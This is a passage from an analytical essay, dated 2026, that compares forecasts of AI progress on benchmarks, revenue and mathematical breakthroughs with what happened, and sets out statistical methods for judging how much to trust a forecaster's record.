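| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
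| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

"Mostly close" slightly overstates how accurate the forecasts were. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but people expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points and they rose by 47.

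Todd's own forecasts missed by more. In August 2025 he joined an expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better.

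The two reviews cover different periods. Both report that AI scored about 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Most of the rise that surprised Todd's forecasters came in the following nine months, after Epoch AI's questions had closed. A forecaster could have predicted 2025 very well and still missed the acceleration in 2026.

The date of a forecast also matters. According to Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey that Epoch AI analysed ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, and the model scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score was already higher than the median earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, and that people who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. The accurate overall median of 40% therefore mixes forecasts that were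 far too low with better-informed ones, so a judge should score the two groups separately.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of questions. Both reviews found that people greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's conclusion sounds more favourable because it gives benchmarks more weight.

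Who is answering probably matters too, along with the horizon, date and questions. By January 2025, Epoch AI's respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath within a year. Seven months later, Todd had newer information but expected only 32% by a deadline a year after theirs. Epoch AI's respondents came mainly from the followers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which most likely explains their higher number. Such a group's record will look good when progress is fast and could look just as bad when it slows.

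Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. If progress multiplies a score, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

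He seems too kind to AI company leaders. He calls them only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. At the slow end of that range, progress was a third as fast as they predicted.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit for this, since they were watching AI improve faster than they had expected, but not much, because a forecast of no large change over 18 months is usually right.

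### The maths problems that researchers expected in 2054

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about future milestones in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2016 survey looked good for years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared its forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and found that, on the broadest view, the experts had been "just right". The surveys' largest misses were in mathematics.

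The later surveys did much worse on mathematics. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers estimated that AI would be able to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22 years and solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. In the December 2024 survey, which Todd cites, the median estimate for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054.

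On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Researchers had expected such a result to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. Earlier, in May 2026, a mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that an AI-generated disproof would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation".

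| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Theorem fit for a top journal in 22 years | May 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Famous unsolved problem by about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study | 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

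The panel's forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and the FrontierMath forecast from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 60% is less of a success than it sounds because it allowed 15 years. Spread evenly, that is only about 4% a year, so the panel was probably nearly as surprised as Todd. The panel's experts disagreed a great deal, so some may have done much better than the median.

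Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but when many people make forecasts, a few will be right about almost anything. We would need to see the rest of his forecasts to know whether he had more foresight than the others.

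Selection can also exaggerate what AI has done in mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and listed only 103 as still open and 93 as partly solved. Mathematicians rarely write papers about problems on which AI made no progress, so these figures don't give a success rate. A fixed list gives a better estimate. FrontierMath's makers posed 49 open problems and had them graded for importance in advance. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five. Ten out of 49 is remarkable for problems that nobody had solved, but it is much lower than 94%. Todd had correctly expected a gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries.

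### Trust in other areas, and how many questions it takes

A good record in one area should raise trust in another only as far as the two depend on the same knowledge. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics, yet in Todd's review they were among the furthest off on AI. Errors can differ even within one subject. In an earlier AI forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to find out how far this carries over to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

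A simple formula shows how to be cautious. Suppose a forecaster gets *h* out of *n* predictions right, and typical forecasters get a share *b* of similar ones right. A reasonable estimate of the forecaster's true hit rate is

(*h* + *k* × *b*) / (*n* + *k*),

where *k* is the number of predictions that the judge thinks it should take to count as much as the typical rate. If *b* is 50% and *k* is 10, four right out of five gives an estimate of 60%, and 40 out of 50 gives 75%. For a related area, the judge can count each result as only a fraction of one. At a fifth each, 40 out of 50 becomes 8 out of 10, and the estimate falls to 65%. The fraction is a matter of judgement, but writing it down makes it harder to treat a successful benchmark forecaster as an authority on jobs.

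The number of questions needed depends on how large a difference the judge is looking for. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is guessing at 50%, a judge needs about 20 independent questions. If the forecaster is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 190. For two people who answer the same questions with probabilities, the number is roughly

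*n* ≈ 7.8 × (*s* / *d*)²,

where *d* is the average difference between their scores and *s* is how much that difference varies from question to question. If their Brier scores differ by 0.03 on average and *s* is 0.2, a judge needs about 350 questions.

Even a whole season of forecasts can be too short to show which of two groups forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points, a statistically significant difference.

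These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. Epoch AI notes that results on its five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because all of them partly measure the same general capability. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty questions are worth about three, and a hundred are still worth only 3.3. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add almost nothing. The judge needs forecasts from several different years, including at least one when progress was slower than people expected, and on subjects that don't all rise and fall with the pace of AI.
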